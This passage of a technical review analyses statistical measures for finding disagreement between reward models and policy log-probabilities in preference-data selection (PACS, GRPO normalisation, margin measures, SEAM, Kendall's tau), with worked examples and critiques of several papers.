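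Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, has the same weakness. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and usually standardises their rewards, which involves dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus random noise. When the true values are close together, the division enlarges tiny differences to a size of about one, and much of what it enlarges is noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 accounts for about 5% of the variance of the rewards if the true values have a standard deviation of 0.9, but 80% if they have a standard deviation of 0.1.

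The paper tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with and without the division. Leaving it out raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, from 57.0% to 61.2%, and on a set of creative-writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. In both cases, the rewards came from a Bradley-Terry reward model. On mathematics problems, where the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the division made little difference. The experiment concerned training, but PACS standardises rewards with the same formula, so noise in a reward model should distort PACS in the same way.

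*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives how quickly the problem grows in GRPO. It proves that the error in a prompt's training signal has a lower limit inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. Halving the rewards' standard deviation therefore quadruples the limit, if nothing else changes.

One possible remedy is to keep each prompt's own mean but divide by a standard deviation computed over all prompts. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) includes both per-prompt and all-prompt scaling in its training experiments. For PACS, all-prompt scaling would solve only half of the problem. If the standard deviations over all prompts were 0.936 for rewards and 0.359 for per-token log-probabilities, F in the shrunken example would still score 2.10. Almost all of that score would come from F's unusual log-probability, although the reward model barely distinguishes F from the other responses.

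A more direct solution is to report the standard deviation of the rewards next to PACS and set aside prompts where it is very small. A less strict option is to choose prompts for review with the sampling scheme that *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* describes for training. The scheme draws prompts with probability proportional to the estimated standard deviation of their rewards, so it seldom picks prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. A developer could then use PACS to choose the responses within each prompt.

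### Identical and nearly identical responses

If all N responses are identical, all the rewards are equal, and so are all the log-probabilities. Both standard deviations are then zero, so PACS is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Programmers often add a small constant to the denominator to prevent an error, but this makes PACS zero, the value for perfect agreement, even though the set contains no information about agreement. This can happen often in safety work, because a language model trained to refuse harmful requests may well produce the same short refusal eight times. Liu and colleagues do not say in their main text how they handle this case. Recording the score as missing would be safer.

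Sometimes the responses to a prompt have equal rewards but different log-probabilities. With a small constant in the denominator, every standardised reward is then zero, and PACS is the absolute value of the standardised log-probability. Its average is about 0.80 if the log-probabilities are normally distributed. As shown below, PACS would have the same average if the two scores had a correlation of 0.5, so a prompt whose responses all receive the same reward would look like one with moderate agreement.

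One different response among eight is more troublesome. Suppose seven samples are the same refusal, with a reward of 1.00 and a summed log-probability of −12, and the eighth is a slightly different refusal with a reward of 1.01 and a log-probability of −15. PACS for the eighth is 5.29, the highest value possible with eight responses. If its reward were 0.99, PACS would be zero for all eight. A difference of 0.02 in the reward, which could easily be noise, moves the score from one end of the scale to the other. Rounding errors can have the same effect when two identical responses receive rewards that differ in the sixth decimal place. Removing duplicates and requiring a minimum spread in the rewards would prevent most of these false alarms.

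### How high one score can go

Liu and colleagues do not derive a scale for PACS in their main text, but the definition is enough to work one out. The N standardised scores for a prompt add up to zero, and their squares add up to N. If one of them is z, the other N − 1 must add up to −z, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at z²/(N − 1). Therefore

$$z^2 + \frac{z^2}{N-1} \le N, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |z| \le \sqrt{N-1}.$$

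PACS is largest when the standardised reward is at one end of this range and the standardised log-probability is at the other, so it cannot exceed 2√(N − 1). The maximum is 3.46 for four responses, 4.47 for six, 5.29 for eight and 15.87 for 64. Developers should not reuse a cut-off chosen for a different sample size, because a score of 4, for example, is quite high with eight responses but impossible with four.

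With only two responses, each standardised score is either 1 or −1, however much the raw scores differ. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) makes the same point about GRPO, where dividing by the standard deviation of two rewards keeps only the sign of their difference. PACS is therefore 0 for both responses if the two models rank them the same way, and 2 for both if they don't. It can't be used to identify which response causes the conflict or to measure how serious the conflict is.

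These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by N. The sample standard deviation divides by N − 1 instead, which multiplies every PACS score by √((N − 1)/N). For eight responses, this lowers scores by about 6% and the maximum from 5.29 to 4.95. Grubbs' test for outliers, as described by NIST, uses the sample version and has the corresponding factor of (N − 1)/√N in its formula. NumPy divides by N by default and PyTorch by N − 1, so two programs can give different scores for the same data. The order of the responses within a prompt is the same either way, but a fixed cut-off can select different ones.

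The maximum is little help in judging which scores are unusual. If both sets of scores were normally distributed and unrelated to each other, about 3% of six-response sets would contain a PACS of 3.53 or more, and about 9% would contain one of 3.20 or more. With eight responses, about 6% of sets would contain a score of 3.53 or more. F's score is therefore fairly unusual for a single prompt. But among 10,000 prompts with six responses each, about 300 would contain a score that high even if the two models' preferences were unrelated.

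### Averages over a prompt

When Liu and colleagues choose which prompts to send to labellers, they average PACS over all the responses to a prompt. To see what this average measures, it helps to start with the squares. Write uᵢ for the standardised reward and vᵢ for the standardised log-probability. The averages of u² and v² are both 1, and the average of the product uv is the linear (Pearson) correlation ρ between rewards and log-probabilities. It follows that

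$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2 = 1 + 1 - 2\rho = 2(1-\rho).$$

The average of the squared PACS scores therefore contains the same information as the correlation. This identity is well known in other fields. *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (2026) uses it to rewrite a correlation distance, and *On Clustering Time Series Using Euclidean Distance and Pearson Correlation* (2016) uses it to argue that researchers who standardise their data before computing distances may in effect be computing a correlation.

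The identity also connects PACS to earlier work on comparing reward functions. Gleave and colleagues define the Pearson distance as √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for perfect correlation to 1 for perfect reversal. The square root of the average squared PACS is twice this distance. The same factor of two appears in *STARC* (2023), which rewrites Gleave and colleagues' distance as half the distance between two normalised rewards.

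Gleave and colleagues use the Pearson distance in a method for comparing two reward functions without training a policy on either. They prove that a small distance limits how much reward one loses by optimising the wrong function. This limit is useful only if the comparison data cover what the optimised policies will do. PACS usually relies on samples from the base model, which may almost never include the responses that training will favour, so a low average PACS does not give a useful guarantee of this kind.

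Liu and colleagues average PACS itself and not its square. The average of a set of non-negative numbers is never greater than the square root of the average of their squares, so

$$\text{mean PACS} \le \sqrt{2(1-\rho)} \le 2.$$

It reaches 2 only if the two scores are perfectly reversed and half of the responses share one reward while the other half share another. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, the difference between the standardised scores is also normal, with a variance of 2(1 − ρ). The average size of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which gives

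$$\text{mean PACS} = 2\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}}.$$

| Correlation ρ | Mean PACS, normal scores | Highest possible mean PACS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.13 | 1.41 |
| −0.5 | 1.38 | 1.73 |
| −1 | 1.60 | 2.00 |

A mean PACS of about 1.13 is therefore the chance level, the value expected when rewards and log-probabilities are unrelated. The normal formula is exact only for a large number of responses, but the chance level for eight is almost the same, at 1.15. Averages for individual prompts vary widely around this level. With eight unrelated pairs of scores, the correlation has a standard deviation of 0.38, and correlations of 0.38 and −0.38 correspond to averages of about 0.9 and 1.3. So an average of 1.3 for one prompt is weak evidence that the two models really disagree about it.

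With the per-token figure, the six-response example has a correlation of −0.33 and an average PACS of 1.18. With the summed figure, these are −0.84 and 1.71. The per-token average is close to the chance level, although five of the six responses are in exactly the same order on both measures and the sixth, F, is far out of place. A developer who selected prompts by this average would probably skip this one and miss F. With the summed figure, the developer would select the prompt because of a conflict that comes mostly from length.

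The average also depends on how evenly the disagreement is spread, so it is not quite identical to a correlation. In the example, it is 72% of its highest possible value for the per-token figure and 89% for the summed figure, compared with 80% for normally distributed scores. A low percentage suggests that a few responses account for most of the disagreement, but the individual scores show this directly and also identify the responses. Averaged PACS is therefore largely another way of measuring correlation, and locating a conflict requires the individual scores.

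## Scoring pairs of responses and whole prompts

Public preference datasets usually have two responses per prompt, in which case PACS can only be 0 or 2. A useful measure for pairs therefore has to record the size of the disagreement. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes three measures that do this by comparing margins. Huang and colleagues want to find the pairs from which a policy will learn most, and they end up avoiding many of the pairs on which the two models disagree most.

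### Reward margins and policy margins

In the datasets they use, a reward model has labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected. The reward margin Δr is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's reward, so it is positive. The policy margin Δr̂ is the same difference in implicit reward, and it is negative if the policy favours the rejected response. At the optimum of the penalised objective the two margins are equal, so the distance between them measures how far the policy still has to move on that pair:

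$$M_1 = |\Delta r - \Delta \hat r|.$$

DPO and SimPO, the training methods in the study, only push the policy margin up. If it is already larger than the reward margin, they will not bring it back down, but M₁ still counts the excess as something to learn. Removing the absolute value fixes this:

$$M_+ = \Delta r - \Delta \hat r.$$

The third measure, alignment potential, compares only the sizes of the margins:

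$$M_{AP} = |\Delta r| - |\Delta \hat r|.$$

The first three pairs in the table below are examples that Huang and colleagues print, and the last two are invented.

| Pair | Reward margin | Policy margin | M₁ | M₊ | M_AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Tabasco and hot sauce are the same | 6.9 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Two similar replies to an invitation to play a game | 0.7 | −0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
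| What Zulu soldiers are called | 6.2 | −5.5 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| Policy almost undecided | 6.2 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Policy margin already larger | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |

M₁ and M₊ are highest for the Zulu pair, where the two models strongly prefer different responses. M_AP is highest where the reward model has a clear preference and the policy has almost none. It doesn't depend on the direction of the policy's preference, so the Zulu pair would still score 0.7 if the policy margin were +5.5. M_AP therefore doesn't measure conflict, although it uses the same two numbers.

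### Why leave out a strong contradiction?

The Zulu prompt contains a summary of the film *Zulu Dawn*, asks what Zulu soldiers are called, and tells the model to output "No answer" if the question is unanswerable. The summary does not give the name, but the reward model gives 11.2 to the answer "Impis" and only 5.0 to a response that correctly says the summary does not state it. The policy's implicit rewards are −8.9 and −3.4 respectively, so it ranks the two responses correctly. The pair's M₊ is 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so a developer who selected pairs by M₊ would train on it and teach the policy to ignore the instruction. Its M_AP is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3, so a developer who selected by M_AP would probably leave it out.

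A contradiction like this can mean that the policy is wrong and needs the training, or that the reward model is wrong. Huang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because other studies have found that language models can often identify the better response themselves. Training on a mislabelled pair also does more harm than leaving out a good one when the dataset has about 60,000 pairs.

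This reasoning is less convincing for the safety training that Liu and colleagues consider. There the base model may favour a harmful answer because it never learned about that kind of harm, and the reward model's low score for that answer may be correct. M_AP would also give such a pair a low score, even though the policy should learn from it.

The Zulu example also depends on how Huang and colleagues compute the implicit reward. The usual log-ratio is zero for every response before training, so they use the per-token log-probability multiplied by a constant. This figure is 2.6 times as far below zero for "Impis" as for the other response, but "Impis" is one word and the other response has 13. If the longer response has more than 2.6 times as many tokens, which is very likely, its summed log-probability is lower. Under the summed measure, the policy would therefore favour "Impis", as the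 reward model does, and the two models would agree on the wrong answer.

M_AP does not exclude every contradiction either. If the Zulu pair's reward margin were 12 instead of 6.2, its M_AP would be 6.5, well above average, and a pair with margins of 6.2 and −0.5 would score 5.7.

To test whether M_AP avoids labelling errors, Huang and colleagues selected the top 10% of pairs by M₊ and the top 10% by M_AP. They sampled 1,000 of the selected pairs and asked GPT-4 which response was better. GPT-4 agreed with the reward model's label more often on the pairs chosen by M_AP, for both Gemma and Llama responses. They show the agreement rates only in charts. This supports the idea that strong contradictions contain more labelling errors than other pairs, though they acknowledge that GPT-4 also makes mistakes. They also did not separate contradictions caused by reward model errors from those caused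 by policy errors, so a developer cannot tell how many useful corrections M_AP discards.

Their theoretical result favours M₁ instead. It compares picking pairs at random with always picking the pair that has the highest M₁, for DPO training in a simplified setting where each response has its own adjustable parameter. For one prompt with ten possible responses, each random pick reduces the expected squared error to 90% of its previous value, while each pick by M₁ reduces it to 80% or less. Picking by M₁ therefore reaches a given accuracy in less than half the steps, and in their simulations random picking took about six times as many. Error here means distance from the policy that is optimal for the given reward, so if the reward is wrong on the contradictory pairs, picking by M₁ moves the policy towards the wrong target faster.

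### Training on the selected pairs

In their first training experiment, Huang and colleagues used Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 60,000, and the labels came from the reward model ArmoRM. They kept the 40% of pairs with the highest M_AP, about 24,000, and trained with SimPO. Training on these pairs rather than a random 40% raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark of open-ended requests, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting by M_AP also did better than selecting the largest reward margins or the smallest policy margins, and this held with a different reward model and with DPO.

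A second experiment started from 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and added 10,000 more pairs. The added pairs came either from further UltraFeedback prompts, without selection, or from prompts the language model had rewritten, with the best pairs selected by reward margin or by M_AP. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model and training method | First 10,000 only | More UltraFeedback | Rewritten, by reward margin | Rewritten, by M_AP |
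|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SimPO | 28.45 | 35.75 | 41.12 | 43.76 |
| Llama, DPO | 29.80 | 42.67 | 39.97 | 42.82 |
| Gemma, SimPO | 56.90 | 66.43 | 66.78 | 66.85 |
| Gemma, DPO | 54.00 | 62.56 | 63.32 | 63.88 |

M_AP has the highest figure in every row, but its gain over adding more prompts is large only for Llama with SimPO, at 8.0 points. In the other three rows, the gain is between 0.2 and 1.3 points.

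These comparisons may also favour M_AP because it has a setting to tune. To put the two margins on a common scale, Huang and colleagues compute

$$M_{AP} = \frac{|\Delta r|}{\sigma_r} - \alpha\,\frac{|\Delta \bar\ell|}{\sigma_\pi},$$

where Δℓ̄ is the difference in per-token log-probability, and σ_r and σ_π are the standard deviations of the two absolute margins over the whole dataset. Dividing by dataset-wide figures means that a tiny reward margin stays tiny, which is an advantage over PACS. The weight α ranged from 0.5 to 5 across their experiments. A weight near zero ranks pairs by reward margin alone, and a very large one ranks them by policy margin alone. Neither of those rival measures has anything to adjust.

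The training comparisons also did not include M₊, so although they show that M_AP is a good way to select pairs, they do not show that this is because it gives contradictions low scores.

### Combining margins from several sources

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) plotted the two margins against each other on four datasets. The reward margins came from a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model, and the implicit margins came from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that they had trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. Here the labels came with the datasets, so either margin could be negative.

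The two margins were only weakly correlated, though Deng and colleagues give no correlation coefficient. Some pairs with a high implicit margin had a strongly negative reward margin, and vice versa. But implicit margins from Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters were strongly correlated with each other, so random noise in the implicit reward does not fully explain the mismatch with the reward model. Two models from the same family may still share a bias, for example towards common wording.

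Their selection method, BeeS, gives low priority to any pair with a low margin from any source. It first converts each margin m into a rough probability that the label is correct:

$$p = \frac{\min(\max(m, L), U) - L}{U - L}.$$

The lower limit L is −2, and the upper limit U depends on where the dataset's large margins become rare. For two sources, the combined probability is

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

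Suppose U is 6. Two margins of 4 give probabilities of 0.75 each and a combined probability of 0.90. If the second margin is 0, its probability is 0.25 and the combined probability falls to 0.50, so a source with no preference counts as evidence against the label. If the second margin is −2 or less, the combined probability is zero. However, the formula gives zero divided by zero for the sharpest contradictions, where one margin is at least U and the other is at most −2. It also assumes that the sources err independently, which would be doubtful for two similar language models.

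Deng and colleagues compared selection methods by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs at a time. The table gives the model's win rates (in percent), as judged by GPT-4, on summaries of Reddit posts, on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and on general instructions after training on UltraFeedback.

| Pairs used for training | Summaries | Dialogues | UltraFeedback |
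|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Highest reward margins | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| Lowest reward margins | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| Highest implicit margins | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Lowest implicit margins | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| BeeS | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| Full dataset | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

Training on the pairs with the lowest margins, where a model most strongly contradicts the label, gave much worse results than training on random pairs on all three tasks. This is better evidence than the GPT-4 check for treating strong contradictions as labelling errors, because it measures the effect on training. It is still indirect, because the contradiction is between the policy and the dataset's label, not between the policy and the reward model. The training loss would not have revealed the problem, because it fell as quickly on the pairs with the lowest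 margins as on those with the highest.

Combining the margins helped a lot on summaries but less in a larger test, in which Deng and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama models on 6,000 pairs from each of two versions of UltraFeedback. BeeS beat the better of the two single margins by only 0.2 to 1.3 points in length-adjusted win rate. The implicit margin worked better on the original dataset and the reward margin on the other, so the main benefit of BeeS may be that developers don't have to know in advance which margin to trust.

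Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They rank pairs by implicit margin and keep the lowest 10%, arguing that a policy learns most from pairs that are difficult for it. DPO multiplies the size of each update by a factor that is 0.5 when the margin is zero, falls towards 0 as the margin grows, and rises towards 1 as it becomes more negative. Qi and colleagues call negative margins undesirable because such margins suggest a reversed label, but they rank by the signed value, so the pairs with the most negative margins come first. The Zulu pair would be near the top of their list, whereas BeeS would give it a probability of zero if it used the same margins.

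On all four datasets, policies trained with DPO on the 10% of data their method selected still had higher length-adjusted win rates than policies trained on a random 10%, by 0.9 to 1.3 points. On three of the four, reward models trained on the full dataset had a higher overall score than those trained on the selected 10%.

Both studies used UltraFeedback, so different data cannot fully explain the conflict. Deng and colleagues selected about 3% of the dataset, and Qi and colleagues selected 10%. If strongly negative margins are rare, most pairs in the larger selection would have margins near zero, and Deng and colleagues found that models trained on such pairs did only slightly worse than models trained on random ones. Qi and colleagues also computed implicit rewards with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already completed its preference training, which may give more reliable margins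 than the small model used by Deng and colleagues, which was trained on 2,000 pairs. Neither study tested these explanations. Before selecting pairs by low implicit margin, it would be sensible to at least read a sample of the negative ones.

### Scoring a prompt by its misleading responses

A prompt has many possible responses, so a score for the whole prompt depends on which of them it includes. Averaged PACS gives equal weight to every response in the sample. SEAM, an earlier metric that Lu and colleagues proposed in 2024, includes only bad responses that the reward model overrates. For a prompt x and a set of bad responses Y, its definition is

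$$\text{SEAM}(x) = \sum_{y\in Y} \pi(y\mid x)\,\epsilon(y), \qquad \epsilon(y) = \max\{r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{good}}),\,0\}.$$

Here y_good is a reference answer of known quality, and ε(y) is the size of the misjudgement. If the reward model overrates a bad response by 0.5 points and the policy produces it 10% of the time, that response contributes 0.05 to the sum. A response that the reward model overrates by 5 points but the policy produces 0.1% of the time contributes only 0.005.

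SEAM and PACS therefore look for different problems. A bad response that is both likely and overrated raises SEAM, but PACS treats it as agreement. SEAM can find this kind of shared error because it starts from responses that are already known to be bad. Lu and colleagues obtain them in three ways, with 30 per prompt:

- The contrast variant takes good answers to similar but different questions, which makes them wrong answers to the question at hand.
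- The GPT variant asks GPT-4 to write worse answers, with factual errors, misunderstandings or irrelevant material.
- The adversarial variant uses automated attacks that alter the text until the reward model prefers it to the good answer.

The third method reliably fools the reward model, but it often produces garbled text that the policy would almost never write. Its responses had average length-adjusted log-probabilities between −9.2 and −9.9, compared with −1.8 and −3.1 for the other two methods.

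The formula Lu and colleagues give for computing SEAM conflicts with its definition. They replace the probability with the length-adjusted log-probability, which makes SEAM negative, and treat the lowest scores as the worst. Suppose the reward model overrates two responses by 2 points each, and their log-probabilities are −1.8 and −9.3. The original definition gives far more weight to the first response, which the policy is more likely to write. With logarithms, the contributions are −3.6 and −18.6, so the second response makes a prompt look worse. If their program follows the formula as printed, it ranks prompts higher for review when the overrated responses are improbable, which is closer to what PACS detects than to SEAM's own definition.

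### How well SEAM worked

Lu and colleagues observed that, beyond a certain quality, better policies and better reward models no longer improved the results of RLHF. To find the cause, they ran the comparison on 1,000 prompts, and the reward model and human annotators disagreed about roughly 40% of the pairs (the abstract says 35%). The prompts were questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The annotators had expertise in computer science and did not know which policy had written each answer.

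Larger models did not reduce the mismatch. When Lu and colleagues built both networks from Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the reward model matched the annotators on 60.5%, 60.7% and 60.4% of pairs, respectively. These rates fit the mismatch figure of 40% better than the figure of 35%. They conclude that scale does not solve the problem, but the larger models were not much better at their separate tasks either. Reward accuracy rose only from 66.1% to 67.6%, assuming that two column headings in the paper's table are swapped, as they appear to be. With 1,000 pairs, a match rate of 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a similarly small improvement in the match rate could easily go unnoticed.

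Lu and colleagues then used SEAM to remove the worst 20% of the prompts before reinforcement learning. All three variants produced better policies than the full set of prompts, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference. The gain was 4.5%, according to the abstract. The GPT variant worked best, followed by the contrast variant and then the adversarial one. However, GPT-4 also graded the final policies, so the GPT variant may have benefited from removing prompts on which the reward model failed to penalise the kinds of fault that GPT-4 penalises.

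In a further test, removing about 40% of the prompts gave the best performance and removing more made it worse, although 20% was chosen as the standard. SEAM has no absolute cut-off for a bad prompt, so a developer would have to repeat a test like this for each new dataset.

The prompts that scored worst on SEAM were also largely the same across models. Lu and colleagues paired policies and reward models of three quality levels and listed the worst 20% of prompts for each pairing. Any two lists shared 64% to 72% of their prompts, compared with about 20% by chance. Much of the score therefore seems to reflect the prompt, or the bad responses written for it, rather than how well a policy and reward model fit together. This overlap makes the lists more reusable but weakens the claim that SEAM measures that fit.

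Removing prompts also loses whatever the policy could have learned from them. As an alternative, Lu and colleagues created five extra training examples for each of the worst 20% of prompts and added them to the training data of both networks. This worked about as well as creating extra examples for every prompt. In the abstract, they report a 4% improvement over standard augmentation.

### Later work on policies and reward models

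*CHARM* (2025) measures the mismatch for a whole policy at once. It uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two models, to estimate how often one policy should beat another. If P is this expected win rate and P̂ is the win rate according to the reward model, the "mismatch degree" is

$$\text{MD} = \left|\frac{\hat P - P}{\max(P,\,1-P)}\right|.$$

Suppose people prefer a policy's answers 40% of the time, but the reward model scores them higher 70% of the time. The mismatch degree is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and the sign before taking the absolute value shows that the reward model overvalues this policy. The measure can reveal a general bias towards one model's style, but it does not identify which prompts or responses cause it.

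Any score computed before training can also become outdated, because the policy gradually starts to write responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* recommends tracking the distribution of rewards during training and looking for responses with unusually high rewards but weak support from independent checks. It also recommends testing whether the policy has improved by a standard other than the reward model used to train it.

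*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) tries to reduce the mismatch directly. In addition to the usual prompt and response, its reward model receives the policy's hidden states, the numbers computed internally as the policy processes text, through a small additional network. The paper proves that this lowers an upper limit on the reward model's error if the added information is well enough aligned with the reward model. Lowering this limit does not guarantee a smaller error in any particular training run, since the actual error may already have been well below the old limit.

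## Comparing whole rankings

Liu and colleagues compare a prompt's two rankings using τ, a measure that the statistician Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938. τ uses only the order of the scores, so unlike PACS, it doesn't require means or standard deviations.

### Counting pairs

To compute τ, take every possible pair of responses to a prompt. A pair is concordant if the more probable response also has the higher reward, and discordant if it has the lower one. With N responses, C concordant pairs and D discordant pairs,

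$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{N(N-1)/2}.$$

The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The Kendall distance is a closely related figure, the share of pairs that are discordant. If there are no ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant, and so

$$\tau = 1 - 2 \times \text{distance}.$$

A τ of 0.6, for example, corresponds to a distance of 0.2, which means that the two models order 20% of the pairs differently.

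Liu and colleagues introduce their "K-T Distance" as a measure of disagreement, but their formula is the one for τ above, so a higher value means more agreement. A reader who took a value of 0.6 for a distance would conclude that the models disagree about 60% of the pairs, when the correct figure is 20%.

The six responses from the earlier sections form 15 pairs. By summed log-probability, their order is A, B, C, F, D, E, and by reward it is F, E, D, C, B, A. Only two pairs are concordant, F with D and F with E, so τ is (2 − 13)/15 ≈ −0.73. By per-token log-probability, the order is E, D, C, B, A, F. The ten pairs among A to E are concordant and the five pairs that include F are discordant, so τ is (10 − 5)/15 ≈ 0.33. Switching from the sum to the per-token average changes the result from strong disagreement to mild agreement.

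The per-token result also shows how τ can obscure a large disagreement about a single response. If one response is first in one ranking and last in the other, and the rest are in the same order, N − 1 pairs are discordant and τ is 1 − 4/N, which is 0.33 for six responses, 0.5 for eight and 0.94 for 64. Scoring more responses makes τ more precise but makes one badly overrated response harder to notice.

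### Ties

Two responses with the same reward form a pair that is neither concordant nor discordant. Ties are rare when a reward model outputs a number with many decimal places, but common when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a language model gives eight different probabilities to eight answers, and the four correct answers are the four most probable. There are 16 concordant pairs and 12 ties. The formula gives τ = 16/28 = 0.57, although no pair is discordant.

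Kendall later proposed a correction, now called τ-b:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(n_0-n_1)(n_0-n_2)}},$$

where n₀ is the total number of pairs, n₁ is the number tied in the first ranking and n₂ is the number tied in the second. In the example, τ-b is 16/√(28 × 16) = 0.76. It is still below 1 because the probabilities separate answers that the rewards treat as equal. A third statistic, Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, divides C − D by C + D and gives 1. Gamma suits a developer who only wants to know whether the two models contradict each other, but it can rest on very few pairs if most are tied.

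When all the rewards are equal, the formula that Liu and colleagues print gives zero, which is also the average for unrelated rankings. τ-b is undefined in this case because it becomes zero divided by zero. An undefined result is more useful because it keeps a prompt with eight identical refusals from counting as evidence in an average.

### Other measures of agreement

Several other statistics compare two rankings, and their values can differ considerably on the same data. Spearman's correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. Pairwise accuracy is the share of concordant pairs, which equals (1 + τ)/2 when there are no ties. It makes most sense when one ranking is the standard for judging the other.

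Top-weighted measures give more importance to the responses at the top of a list. One is the reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the language model's rank for the response with the highest reward. Another is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which comes from research on search engines. Here, each response gets a value from 5 for the most probable to 0 for the least probable. The discounted cumulative gain is the sum of these values, each divided by log₂(position + 1), where position is the response's place in the reward ranking. NDCG is that sum divided by the highest sum that any order could achieve.

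| Measure | Per-token log-probability | Summed log-probability | Average for unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 0.33 | −0.73 | 0 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.14 | −0.83 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | −0.33 | −0.84 | 0 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 67% | 13% | 50% |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| NDCG | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

With the per-token figure, τ is positive but the Pearson correlation is negative, because of response F. The Pearson correlation, which is closely tied to average PACS, depends on how extreme F's scores are. Spearman's correlation depends only on F moving five places, and τ only on F's order being reversed relative to five other responses. This makes τ the least sensitive of the three to a single extreme response, which is an advantage if the extreme score is an error but a disadvantage if it is what the developer wants to find.

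Both top-weighted measures are below their chance level because the response with the highest reward is the least probable. These measures suit cases where training will strongly favour the highest-scoring responses, but their values can be misleading. For example, with six responses, even a complete reversal has an NDCG of 0.61, so a value of 0.74 indicates less agreement than it seems to.

None of these rank measures accounts for how far apart the rewards of two responses are. A reversal counts the same in τ whether the rewards differ by 0.001 or by three points. A low τ may therefore come partly from near-ties that a slightly different reward model would order the other way. A simple way to check is to recompute τ without the near-ties.

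### How much of one prompt's score is chance

Even if rewards and probabilities are completely unrelated, τ for a single prompt will rarely be exactly zero. For unrelated rankings without ties, its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\tau) = \frac{2(2N+5)}{9N(N-1)}.$$

For the eight responses that Liu and colleagues use, this is 42/504 = 0.083, and the standard deviation is 0.29.

The exact probabilities come from counting permutations. If the two rankings are unrelated, then for any order of the eight responses by reward, all 8! = 40,320 orders by probability are equally likely. τ is −0.5 or lower when at least 21 of the 28 pairs are discordant, which happens in 2,191 orders, or 5.4%. So about one prompt in twenty will reach −0.5 by chance. A normal distribution with the same standard deviation would slightly underestimate this probability, at 4.2%.

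| Responses | Pairs | Standard deviation of τ | Chance of −0.5 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.49 | 17% |
| 8 | 28 | 0.29 | 5.4% |
| 16 | 120 | 0.19 | 0.3% |
| 64 | 2,016 | 0.09 | Practically zero |

If a developer screens 10,000 prompts with eight responses each and selects those with a τ of −0.5 or lower, about 540 will qualify even if the two models' rankings are unrelated. In the six-response example, 2.8% of random orders would give a τ of −0.73 or lower, so the result with the summed figure is unlikely to be due to chance. But 23% of random orders would give a τ of 0.33 or higher, so the per-token result is not good evidence of agreement.

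An average of τ over many prompts is much more precise than a single value. With 1,000 unrelated prompts, the standard deviation of the average is 0.29/√1,000, or about 0.009. An average of −0.05 would then be more than five standard deviations from zero, although a τ of −0.05 for one prompt could easily be due to chance. If the real agreement varies from prompt to prompt, the average is less precise, but its standard error still cannot be much above 0.03, because τ always lies between −1 and 1.

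An average near zero can also mean that the models agree on half of the prompts and disagree on the other half. The spread of the individual values helps detect this. With eight responses per prompt, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.29. If the observed standard deviation is 0.45, the real differences between prompts have a standard deviation of roughly √(0.45² − 0.29²) = 0.34. A developer would then know that some prompts have real conflicts, and could draw more responses for the prompts with the lowest values to find out which.

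### Why the average should be taken within prompts

Pooling the responses to all prompts into one list and computing a single τ would give a misleading result, because neither rewards nor summed log-probabilities are comparable across prompts.

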